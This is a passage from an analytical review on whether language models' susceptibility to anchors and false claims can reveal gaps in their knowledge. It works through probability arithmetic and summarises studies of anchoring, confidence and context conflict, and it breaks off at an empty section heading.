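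Let p be the probability of the anchor's candidate on the control prompt, so that the other candidates share 1 − p. A push of d, meaning an addition of d to the anchor candidate's logit, multiplies its share by e^d and leaves the rest as they were. The shares now add up to 1 − p + p·e^d, and dividing by this total gives the new probability:

p' = p·e^d / (1 − p + p·e^d)

Only the anchor's candidate gains probability, so the total variation distance is p' − p. This simplifies to

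p' − p = p(1 − p)(e^d − 1) / (1 − p + p·e^d)

The factor p(1 − p) is close to 0 when p is close to 0 or 1, so the same push hardly moves the probability of a candidate that the model has nearly ruled out or nearly settled on. A push of 1 can move a probability by at most about 0.245, which happens when p is about 0.38. The diffuse model gave 64 a probability of 0.30, so its shift was close to this maximum.

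The formula does not depend on which answer is right. Suppose a misinformed model starts at (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), almost sure that Gandhi died at 64. If the slot machine stops on 78, the right answer, and adds 1 to its logit, the probability of 78 rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The distance is 0.03, the same as for the model that was confident of the right answer. We would therefore expect Owusu and Feldman's finding that confidently wrong models resist anchors.

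| Measure | Diffuse model | Confident model | Misinformed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control prompt (64, 72, 78) | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Anchor | 64 | 64 | 78 |
| Anchored prompt (64, 72, 78) | 0.54, 0.26, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.08, 0.05 |
| Change in expected value (years) | −2.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total variation distance | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
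| Persuasion (nats) | 0.122 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Susceptibility, anchors of 64 and 78 (nats) | 0.082 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Anchoring index, from expected values | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Push on the anchor's logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model can also resist an anchor without being confident of any answer. One that starts at (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) gives equal probability to Gandhi having died at 72 and at 78, but it too moves by only 0.03 when the anchor is 64, because it already gave 64 a low probability. The students who had learned the range of African populations, but not which figure belonged to which country, were in a similar position. A small shift therefore shows that the model found the anchor's value improbable, but not necessarily that it knew the answer.

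Measures that use probabilities therefore partly repeat information from the control prompt. If every anchor pushed every question equally hard, so that d was constant, a researcher could predict each shift from the control prompt and would learn nothing from the anchored one. Studies should still find a negative relationship between a model's certainty on the control prompt and its total variation distance. Only differences in d can provide information beyond the model's confidence, so d is the more useful quantity to compare.

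### Recovering the push

In the example, d is the change in the log odds of the anchor's candidate:

d = ln [ p' / (1 − p') ] − ln [ p / (1 − p) ]

The log odds of 64 rise by 1 in both models, as they should, from −0.85 to 0.15 in the diffuse model and from −3.89 to −2.89 in the confident one.

Owusu and colleagues use a closely related quantity. They subtract the logit of the anchor's answer from the logit of the correct answer, and measure how much this difference changes from the control prompt to the anchored one. A negative change means that the logit of the anchor's answer has risen relative to that of the correct answer. In the example, the change is −1 for both the diffuse and the confident model.

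This measure compares only two answers. If an anchor raised the logit of 72 and left the logits of 64 and 78 unchanged, the measure would show no change. It also requires an answer key, and it cannot describe the misinformed model, because there the anchor is the correct answer and the difference is always 0. The log odds of the anchor's answer against all the others avoid the last two problems, so they suit a test meant to work without an answer key.

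Owusu and colleagues tested their measure on 100 questions with four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average change was negative for every model and both kinds of anchor. Across questions, the change correlated with the shift in expected value, with coefficients from 0.18 to 0.75.

Their averages for high anchors show that a larger shift in logits can come with a smaller shift in probabilities. In base Llama, the logit difference fell by 0.31 and the expected value rose by 4.2 per cent of the candidates' range. In the instruction-tuned version, the logit difference fell by 1.41, more than four times as much, but the expected value rose by only 2.3 per cent of the range. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made Llama more resistant to high anchors if we compare expected values, but less resistant if we compare logits. One possible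 explanation is that instruction tuning left the model more confident, so that a larger change in logits moved less probability.

Another possibility is that instruction tuning scaled up all the logits. If a model's logits all double, every push doubles too, even though the anchor's influence relative to the rest of the prompt hasn't changed. This makes pushes easier to compare between questions within one model than between models.

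The push is also hardest to estimate when the model is confident. The confident model gives 64 a probability of 0.02 without the anchor and 0.05 with it. In 100 sampled answers to each prompt, 64 would appear about twice without the anchor and five times with it, and chance could easily produce or erase a difference that small. Measuring d reliably requires access to the model's probabilities or a very large number of samples.

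A real anchor may also shift the logits of several candidates at once. A slot machine that stops on 64 might raise the logit of 67 as well as that of 64, and then no single d describes the effect. Each candidate's logit shifts by its own amount, and only the differences between these shifts affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

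### The anchor as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, describes pushes of this kind. It multiplies the probability of each candidate by how likely the evidence would be if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Multiplying a probability by a number is the same as adding the number's natural logarithm to the logit. A push of 1 towards 64 is therefore the correct response for someone who thinks the slot machine was about 2.7 times as likely to stop on 64 if Gandhi died at 64 as if he died at another age.

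For quantities on a continuous scale, there is a simple formula if both the model's own estimate and the anchor's supposed error follow a bell curve. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of the model's own estimate, and let t be the noise it attributes to the anchor, meaning how far it expects such a number to be from the truth. Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its spread. The new estimate is

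new estimate = own estimate + w × (anchor − own estimate), where w = s² / (s² + t²)

If the model's estimate is much more precise than the anchor, s is small compared with t and the weight w is near 0. If the estimate is very uncertain, s is large and w approaches 1 for any fixed t. Estimates of Bose's invented quantities moved about as far as the anchors did, which fits a weight near 1.

The spreads of the three distributions in the example are 5.4 years for the diffuse model, 2.5 for the confident one and 2.9 for the misinformed one. If each model treats the anchor as a hint with a noise of 10 years, the weights are 0.23, 0.06 and 0.08. The diffuse model's estimate then moves 1.7 years towards 64, the confident model's 0.8 years towards 64 and the misinformed model's 1.0 year towards 78. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes a bell curve and each distribution has only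 three ages. As with the logits, the formula accounts for the model's certainty but not for whether the model is right.

A truly irrelevant anchor should have no weight. The slot machine is just as likely to stop on 64 whether Gandhi died at 64, 72 or 78, so Bayes' rule multiplies all three probabilities by the same amount, and rescaling returns them to their original values. In the continuous formula, this corresponds to an infinite t, which makes w equal to 0 however large s is.

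The Bayesian account explains why a hint shifts a confident model's estimate less, but not why an irrelevant number shifts an estimate at all. For that to happen, the model has to treat the number as informative, perhaps because numbers that come before a question in ordinary text are usually related to the answer. The proposed test would then depend on the model mistaking an irrelevant number for a relevant one, and it would fail on a model that never made this mistake, even if that model knew very little.

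Even when a model makes the mistake, a single shift cannot separate s from t. A small shift may mean that the model has a precise estimate or that it treats the slot machine's number as weak evidence. Comparing shifts across questions reveals differences in knowledge only if t stays about the same relative to the quantities involved, which is hard to guarantee. For example, 64 is a plausible age but not a plausible population for Ghana, so a model may give a slot machine's 64 more weight when the question is about age.

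The psychology paper *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* makes a similar distinction for people. It separates anchoring bias, which has to be present for any effect to occur, from noise in a person's judgement, which changes the size of the effect. In 11 experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring effects grew with the size of the quantity, for example in counts of dots and in the prices people would pay for hotels. The paper's explanation is that larger quantities leave a wider range of plausible values. In the formula, s changed between items while the bias towards the anchor could stay the same.

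Some evidence suggests that language models weigh relevant cues in roughly this way. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate quantities such as the ratio of two lines' lengths. They described each model's answers as a precision-weighted average of the observation and a prior guess, which is the formula above with the observation in place of the anchor. They then blurred the images or gave the model more information about the usual range. Either change should make a model rely more on its prior guess, and the more capable models often did.

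Any tendency to drift towards a fixed value would produce the same straight-line pattern as Bayesian reasoning, so Ma and colleagues looked at how the weights changed rather than treating a good fit to the formula as proof. High accuracy did not guarantee sensible weights. GPT-5 Mini made almost no errors on the text versions of the tasks but combined text with images inefficiently.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) models the combination of two conflicting cues as a prior plus a separately weighted contribution from each cue. Like d, the weights are meant to measure how strongly a cue influences a model, separately from the model's prior. But the cues in both studies were real evidence about the answer, so neither study shows how much weight models give to a number they have reason to ignore.

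### The anchor as a starting point

Another theory explains how an irrelevant number could affect an estimate even if no one treats it as evidence. Lieder and colleagues (2018) propose that people start from the anchor and repeatedly consider small changes to it. They always accept a change that makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes accept one that makes it less plausible. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But each step takes time and later steps improve the estimate less, so it can be rational to stop while the estimate is still too close to the anchor.

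Knowledge helps in this theory because it gives the steps a direction. Someone who is fairly sure that Gandhi died at about 78 finds 66 much more plausible than 64, and 68 more plausible still, so nearly every step they accept goes up. Someone with only a vague idea finds these ages about equally plausible, accepts steps both up and down, and moves away from 64 more slowly. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a similar model of how people learn, in which an anchor biases their beliefs when they stop sampling new values too soon to outweigh it.

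The theory predicts that people will stay closer to the anchor when their time is more valuable. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, 2017) reports experiments in which people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was larger, and more when the penalty for errors was larger. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differed so much from the usual ones that the effect may not have been anchoring. In one of their own four studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Those with a time limit worked about twice as fast as those without one, but the anchors did not affect them significantly more. However, they did not report feeling more hurried, so this may not have been a severe test.

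Owusu and Feldman suggest that anchoring in language models may reflect a comparable trade-off between uncertainty and computation, but their experiment did not vary the amount of computation. A model that scores candidate answers without writing out reasoning does about the same amount of computation for each token, however uncertain it is. To apply the theory to such a model, one would have to identify something inside it that corresponds to taking more steps away from the anchor.

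## Confident errors resist anchors too

If an irrelevant number pushed every answer equally hard, a model that was confident in a wrong answer would resist the number as well as one that was confident in the right answer. Owusu and Feldman ran the most direct test so far of whether susceptibility depends on what a model knows or on how confident it is. In the small models they studied, it depended on confidence.

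### The experiment

The study tested six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50 questions with numerical answers. Two were base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have only learned to continue text, and two were their instruction-tuned versions. The other two were a Llama and a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of a larger model, a process called distillation. Instruction tuning and distillation are both forms of post-training.

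Each model scored nine candidate answers to every question under a control prompt, a prompt with a low number from the slot machine and one with a high number. Comparing each anchored prompt with the control gives two shifts per question per model, or 600 observations across six models and 50 questions.

The shift is the total variation distance between the two sets of nine probabilities. Certainty and accuracy are both computed from the model's probabilities on the control prompt. Certainty is how concentrated those probabilities are, whichever candidate the model favours, and accuracy is how well they agree with the true answer. In the earlier three-age example, the confident and the misinformed model are equally certain, but only the confident one is accurate.

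Owusu and Feldman then fitted regressions that use both certainty and accuracy to predict the shift. The coefficient on accuracy shows whether more accurate observations shift less than others with the same certainty.

### What predicted the shifts

Greater certainty was associated with smaller shifts. Pooling all 600 observations gave a coefficient of −0.037, but the observations are not independent, because each question supplies twelve of them and each model a hundred. A mixed-effects regression, which accounts for this grouping, gave −0.052. Both coefficients depend on the units of certainty, so they show the direction of the relationship but not how closely the two are related.

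Once the regression included certainty, accuracy had no detectable additional effect (p = 0.48 and 0.74). Models that were confidently wrong resisted the anchors about as well as models that were confidently right. A larger set of 99 questions gave the same findings.

The 82.5 per cent of shifts that went towards the anchor were not spread evenly across the models. The base models were much more consistent than the instruction-tuned ones:

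| Model | Shifts towards the low anchor | Shifts towards the high anchor | Correlation between distance and size of change in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 92% | 92% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 92% | 96% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 50% | 86% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama | 92% | 84% | 0.70 |
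| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 74% | 90% | 0.42 |

The link between certainty and resistance to anchors was stronger after post-training. But nearly a third of the shifts in the instruction-tuned models went away from the anchor, so the stronger link may be between certainty and stability in general.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, makes models less well calibrated, so their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. If both results hold for the same models, post-training makes a small shift better evidence that a model is certain, even though that certainty is a weaker sign that it is correct.

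High anchors produced larger shifts than low ones. The model's knowledge of Gandhi is the same whichever number the slot machine shows, so it can't explain the difference. The choice of candidates may contribute. On the Gandhi question, the two anchors, 64 and 79, are the ends of the candidate list, and the right age is 1 year from the high anchor but 14 years from the low one. A model that favours ages in the high seventies is likely to give 79 some probability and 64 very little, and an equal push has less effect on a candidate the model has almost ruled out.

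### Consequences for the argument

The proposed test's first premise is that a cue shifts a model's answers more when the model's probability is less concentrated. The experiment supports this for irrelevant numbers.

It weakens the second premise, that a less concentrated distribution reflects weaker knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a later study of the same effect, notes in summarizing the earlier results that low-confidence models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A defender of the premise could reply that an accurate but uncertain model knows less than an accurate and certain one. That seems fair, but it changes what the test detects, because "weak knowledge" then includes right answers that the model is unsure of. If knowing means being right, the premise holds only as often as certainty and accuracy coincide, which the regressions do not measure.

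A model that is confidently wrong can also shift little, so a small shift doesn't prove knowledge. Someone who trusted every answer that the slot machine barely shifted would accept the misinformed model's 64 as readily as the confident model's 78.

### How much of the link is arithmetic

Part of the link is arithmetic, because an equal push moves concentrated probabilities less. This doesn't weaken the first premise, which doesn't depend on why the link exists, but it may mean that the shift contains no information beyond the model's certainty.

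Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested a version of this objection on a much stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4. They used random letter strings as the cue, putting about 10,000 tokens of them before each of 1,690 benchmark questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question with the strings and 20 without, and compared the shares of correct answers. They measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the share correct without the strings. This value is largest when the model is right half the time.

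Answers changed more on questions where the model was uncertain. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the squared change in log odds was 0.66 when both quantities came from the same sampled answers, but it fell to 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues computed them from separate answers. Much of the original correlation therefore came from sampling noise that the two quantities shared, although using fewer answers for each estimate also lowers a correlation. They estimated that the highest correlation they could have observed with so few answers was about 0.43.

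The remaining correlation of 0.21 is hard to explain by arithmetic alone, because an equal push changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability. When Zhang and colleagues simulated giving every question the same push, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.04. Uncertain questions thus seem to receive larger pushes, at least from meaningless text. However, uncertainty did not predict whether the text would make the model more or less accurate on a question.

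These results don't extend to confident errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times and a model that gives 20 different wrong answers both have s = 0, so both count as certain. A change from one wrong answer to another also counts as no change. Owusu and Feldman avoid both problems, as well as sampling noise, by using the probabilities of all nine candidates. But because they use total variation distance, we can't tell how much of their link would remain if they measured change in log odds.

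### Accuracy within nine candidates

The list of candidate answers limits how wrong a model can be in the experiment. All nine ages on the Gandhi question lie between 64 and 79, so the largest possible error is 14 years, and a confidently wrong model may be only a few years off. The experiment does not cover models that invent an absurd age, and these might respond to anchors differently.

Rescaling the scores can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the right age is 78, and a model gives 80 a probability of 0.90, 78 a probability of 0.08, and all the other candidates 0.02 between them. Since 80 is not on the list, rescaling raises the probability of 78 to 0.80, and a model that would almost always answer wrongly now counts as fairly certain of the right age. If this happens on many questions, accurate and inaccurate models get more similar scores, which makes a real effect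 of accuracy harder to detect.

### Predicting shifts and predicting errors

The regressions ask whether accuracy predicts the shift. A detector has to do the reverse and predict errors from the shift, usually without knowing the model's certainty. An invented example shows how different the answers can be. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its shift depends only on how certain it is:

| | Questions | Right | Wrong | Shift |
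| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 60 | 54 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Unsure | 40 | 16 | 24 | 0.24 |

With certainty held fixed, right and wrong answers shift by exactly the same amount, so accuracy would have a coefficient of 0. Of the 40 answers with shifts above 0.10, 24 are wrong, compared with only 6 of the other 60, so a detector that flagged those shifts would still find most of the errors. It would work because this model is more often wrong when it is less certain. The null result for accuracy therefore does not show that susceptibility is useless for finding errors.

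The same null result also counts against a more ambitious claim, that the anchor reveals something about errors that certainty does not. In the example, anyone who could see the model's certainty would flag the same 40 answers without using an anchor, and both methods would miss the 6 confident errors. An anchor could help find those errors only if they shifted by a different amount from confident right answers, and Owusu and Feldman looked for such a difference and did not find one. High p-values don't prove that there is no difference, especially with such a narrow range of possible errors.

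A full test would first check whether susceptibility to irrelevant numbers predicts which answers are wrong. It would then check whether confidence and susceptibility together predict errors on new questions better than confidence alone. The questions should range from facts the model certainly knows to facts it cannot know, with enough popular misconceptions to produce confident errors. Measuring confidence and susceptibility on separate samples would keep the same sampling noise from affecting both. Converting each shift in probability to a shift in log odds would remove most of the arithmetic link between confidence and the size of the shift.

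### The closest tests so far

No published study seems to have taken both steps with irrelevant numbers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, took the first with neutral sentences on the same topic as the question. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. For each question they sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without. For short answers, their consistency score is

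consistency = 1 − ½ × sum over answers of (share with added sentences − share without)²

We can compute the score without an answer key. If we replaced the added sentences with the anchor of 64 from the earlier example, the diffuse model would score 0.957 and the confident model 0.999.

Wu and colleagues used AUROC to test whether low consistency scores went with errors. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, and 0.5 is guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the consistency score averaged 0.823 over 16 models. A simpler method, which measures how often a model repeats its answer when given the same prompt again, averaged 0.792. The consistency score also had the higher average on the other five benchmarks, from arithmetic problems (0.917 against 0.861) to a high-school statistics exam (0.597 against 0.577).

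On SimpleQA, the consistency score did better than repetition for ten models, worse for five and equally well for one. GPT-4.1 was among the five, with 0.742 for consistency and 0.762 for repetition. When Wu and colleagues replaced the on-topic sentences with random web text, a more clearly irrelevant cue, the average fell from 0.823 to 0.801, barely better than repetition.

They also found many questions, especially in the statistics exam, that models answered consistently but usually incorrectly. They call these questions "biased" and suggest that the models share misconceptions about them. The slot machine fails to expose confident errors like these, and they may explain why the consistency score was barely better than guessing on that exam.

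Wu and colleagues compare their score with confidence measures side by side. This comparison does not establish the second step, because two scores can have similar AUROCs by ranking the same questions in the same order, in which case combining them adds nothing.

One of their own checks supports this concern. They replaced the consistency score with the average agreement between answers given with and without the added sentences, and obtained an AUROC of 0.813. If the added sentences had no effect, this version would measure only how often the model repeats its answer. In the earlier example, the diffuse model would score 0.34 without the anchor and 0.33 with it, while the confident model would score 0.82 and 0.79, so nearly all of the difference between the models comes from their confidence.

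The main score may have the same problem. Under the published formula, a model whose answers vary widely in both conditions should score near 1, because two widely scattered sets of answers are never far apart. Llama 3.2 3B gets very few SimpleQA questions right and seldom repeats an answer, but its scores differed from its accuracy by only 0.049 on average, so they were low too. Perhaps the experiments used a calculation closer to the agreement version. If so, the reported advantage is weaker evidence about shifts than it appears.

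Some evidence on the second step comes from showing models claims about the answer. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) showed a model possible answers one at a time and asked whether each was correct. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might separately give 60 per cent to his being born in 1980 and 60 per cent to 1990. These add up to 120 per cent, which shows that merely seeing a claim makes the model more inclined to accept it.

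They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, with ten candidate answers for each. If the model's errors were mostly confident misconceptions, the totals should have been similar on questions it got right and questions it got wrong. Both the mean and median totals were higher on the questions it got wrong, although the model rejected nearly every candidate on some of those. So on this question set, the model tended to be more easily swayed when it was wrong.

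Wang and Stengel-Eskin also divided the model's stated confidence in its answer by this total and averaged the result with how often the model repeated the answer. With 10 calls to the model, this average was better calibrated than repetition alone with 100. This suggests that responses to a cue can add information to repeated sampling. But some of the gain may come from the stated confidence rather than from measuring how easily claims sway the model. A proposed answer is also a relevant cue, unlike a slot machine's number.

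Susceptibility adds information beyond confidence only if a cue moves some equally confident answers more than others. This happens when the cue is a challenge or a false claim. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) matched beliefs by the probability that a model gave them, then challenged the model repeatedly in conversation. It also scored each belief's stability from its relationship to the model's other beliefs. In 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, beliefs with lower stability scores moved more on average.

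*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) started with 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. The model's accuracy fell sharply when the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Repeated sampling had therefore missed differences in resistance. But all 995 original answers were correct, so these differences could not have helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

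The best available evidence on how irrelevant numbers affect a larger model is Bose's experiment with gpt-oss-120B. Anchors typically had no effect on the model's answers about known facts and an almost complete effect on its estimates of invented quantities. Telling the model that it was in a study of anchoring barely changed the result, so it was probably not just acting out a famous experiment. But the model was presumably both right and sure about the known facts, and could not have been either about the invented quantities, so the experiment does not separate knowledge from confidence. Even complete ignorance did not always make the model follow the anchor, since on 3 to 4 per cent of the invented items it rejected an implausibly small number and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

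## Shifts that do not come from missing knowledge

The proposed test's third premise is that only weak knowledge explains a shift. Researchers can check this by keeping a model's knowledge the same, changing something else, and seeing whether the shift changes. They have varied how the prompt describes the number, how long the model reasons, and whether the model commits to an answer before it sees the cue. All three seem to affect how far answers move.

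### When the number looks like a hint

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models the same numbers with two different descriptions. The experiment used 50 questions about real quantities, each with a high anchor of 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor of the true value divided by 1.5. One prompt presented the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. The other presented it as coming from a "reliable reference source". Because the quantities differed greatly in size, Jhang calculated the anchoring index from natural logarithms:

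index = (ln estimate after high anchor − ln estimate after low anchor) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

An index of 1 now means the estimates differ by the same factor as the anchors. The last column of the table, from a pilot with ten other questions, shows how often the model knew the answer without an anchor.

| Model | Index, random generator | Index, reliable source | Answers known in the pilot |
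| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.04 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 0.03 | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 | −0.02 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 15% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored numbers described as random, but their answers moved almost half the full distance when the same numbers were described as coming from a reliable source. The models knew the same things about each question under both descriptions, so their knowledge can't explain the difference. In the Bayesian formula, the description changed t, the noise the model assigns to the anchor, but not s, the spread of its own estimate.

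GPT-6.1 Sol probably deferred to the reliable source sometimes, even on questions it could answer. Suppose it knew 80 per cent of the main questions, as in the pilot, and the source did not affect its answers to them. Its average index of 0.43 would then require an index above 2 on the remaining questions, which is unlikely because those answers would have to overshoot the anchors by a wide margin.

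The last two rows are much less informative. Jhang's main analysis used one answer per prompt, so an uncertain model can appear to shift a long way by chance, even if the anchor had no effect on it. The 95 per cent interval for Qwen3-8B's 0.95 runs from −0.20 to 2.24, and the one for gpt-oss-120B's 0.04 runs from −0.92 to 0.97.

Jhang also describes AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues (2026) that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. The distinction matters because many studies of "anchoring" use numbers that a sensible reader would take seriously. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) examines how a number in the prompt changes how many errors a model reports in a short passage. If the prompt contains a 7, the model may treat it as a request to find seven errors.

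Earlier scores can have a similar effect on models that grade text. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts added that the text was a revision and gave its previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. With this addition, seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, although the texts were the same and the models could read them in full.

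A text has no single correct grade, so these shifts might reflect aleatoric uncertainty. But the researchers also tested a classification task from industry, with correct labels supplied by people. An earlier wrong label made models abandon about 10 per cent of the judgments they had got right without it. The models had no reason to think the scores or labels were arbitrary, so these cues were closer to false claims than to a number from a slot machine.

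### Model size, reasoning and training

Larger models and models trained to reason usually resist irrelevant numbers better. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models, all now old, on the 100 SynAnchors questions. For 60 of them, the model first answered whether the true value was higher or lower than an anchor (for instance, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then gave an estimate. The other 40 put an irrelevant number before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

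For the comparison questions, Huang and colleagues calculated the anchoring index from median estimates and took its absolute value. For the irrelevant numbers, they used the average relative difference between answers with and without the number. They counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and either the index was above 0.4 or the relative difference was above 0.2.

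| Model | Index, comparison questions | Relative difference, irrelevant numbers | All questions counted as anchored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 0.54 | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 0.30 | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.23 | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 0.23 | 51.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.27 | 34.7% |
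| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.16 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.11 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 0.08 | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 0.11 | 25.0% |

Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers the models did not already know, but this does not show that size and reasoning reduce anchoring independently of knowledge. A model can lack the exact weight of a pelican and still have a good idea of the range, and larger models probably know more ranges. The comparison questions also mix facts with matters of opinion. When Jhang reused this part of SynAnchors, Jhang removed 19 of its 60 questions because they had no factual answer. A shift on those 19 could not show that a model lacked a fact.

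Another weakness of the relative difference is that it would not be 0 even without an anchor. In the earlier example with three candidate ages, two answers from the diffuse model to the same control prompt differ by 8.3 per cent on average, compared with 1.9 per cent for the confident model. Requiring statistical significance stops this variation alone from counting as anchoring, but the sizes in the table still combine the effect of the number with the usual variation in each model's answers.

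Jhang reports that Lou and Sun (2026) found persistent anchoring in stronger GPT models, which neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint removed. The disagreement with SynAnchors may come largely from differences in the cues. Huang and colleagues describe Lou and Sun's hints as facts and expert opinions, which a capable model has good reason to use. A model that gets better at judging sources should follow random numbers less and expert opinions more. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 come close to this pattern.

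In the grading experiment, too, larger models were not consistently less affected by a cue that looked relevant. The previous score lowered the grades given by the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.25 points, but those given by the 8-billion and 70-billion models by only 0.01 and 0.03. Grades from the two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, shifted more than any of these. In a separate check on one model and task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the information reduced the effect.

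Gemini 3.8 Flash comes closest to separating the effect of reasoning from that of knowledge, because the same model was run with low and high reasoning effort. Its index for the reliable source was 0.22 with low effort and 0.01 with high effort. The evidence is weak because the 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly. If the difference is real, a detector would rate the same model as more knowledgeable only because it had reasoned for longer.

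### Following the context whatever the model knows

A false claim can change a model's answers so strongly that its knowledge hardly matters. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer before each of 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. The study divided the questions into three groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough indication of how often the fact appeared in training.

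Four of the five models followed the false claim almost regardless of how popular the subject was, giving the wrong answer on 97 to 100 per cent of the least popular subjects and 94 to 99 per cent of the most popular. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 95 per cent of the least popular subjects but only 72 per cent of the most popular.

The study then asked each model the question, told it that a new source disagreed with its answer, and asked again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false claim 85 per cent of the time, down from 99, and GPT-5.5 followed it 84 per cent of the time, down from 98. The subject's popularity affected this rate in all five models. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, followed the false claim on 85 per cent of the least popular subjects but 54 per cent of the most popular.

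These results seem to conflict with Owusu and Feldman's finding that models resist irrelevant numbers better when they are certain. The two studies measured certainty differently, and page views do not show how sure a particular model is of a particular fact. But page views did predict resistance once the models had committed to an answer, so a poor measure of certainty cannot fully explain the conflict.

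The strength of the cue may explain the rest. The table shows how the probability of 64 rises in the confident and diffuse models from the earlier example as a cue adds more to its logit.

| Push on the logit of 64 | Confident model | Diffuse model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A push of 8 brings both models to almost the same answer, while a push of 4 still leaves them far apart. A direct false claim may be like the larger push, and the same claim made after the model has committed to an answer may be like the smaller one. The slot machine's number is weaker than either. If so, the first premise can hold for irrelevant numbers and appear to fail for false claims, because the claims are strong enough to hide differences in certainty that a weaker cue would reveal.

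How far a model follows the context also depends on what the prompt asks it to do. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they followed its false claim nearly 100 per cent of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model, though the instruction cannot have changed what they knew.

Irrelevant text can have a similar effect without suggesting a rival answer. Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who tested six models with a passage placed before the question. In over 60 per cent of cases, the models dropped the answer they had given without the passage, whether or not the passage was relevant. If current models still behave similarly, comparing an anchored prompt with a bare question will make a model seem to lack knowledge it has.

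### Small shifts without knowledge

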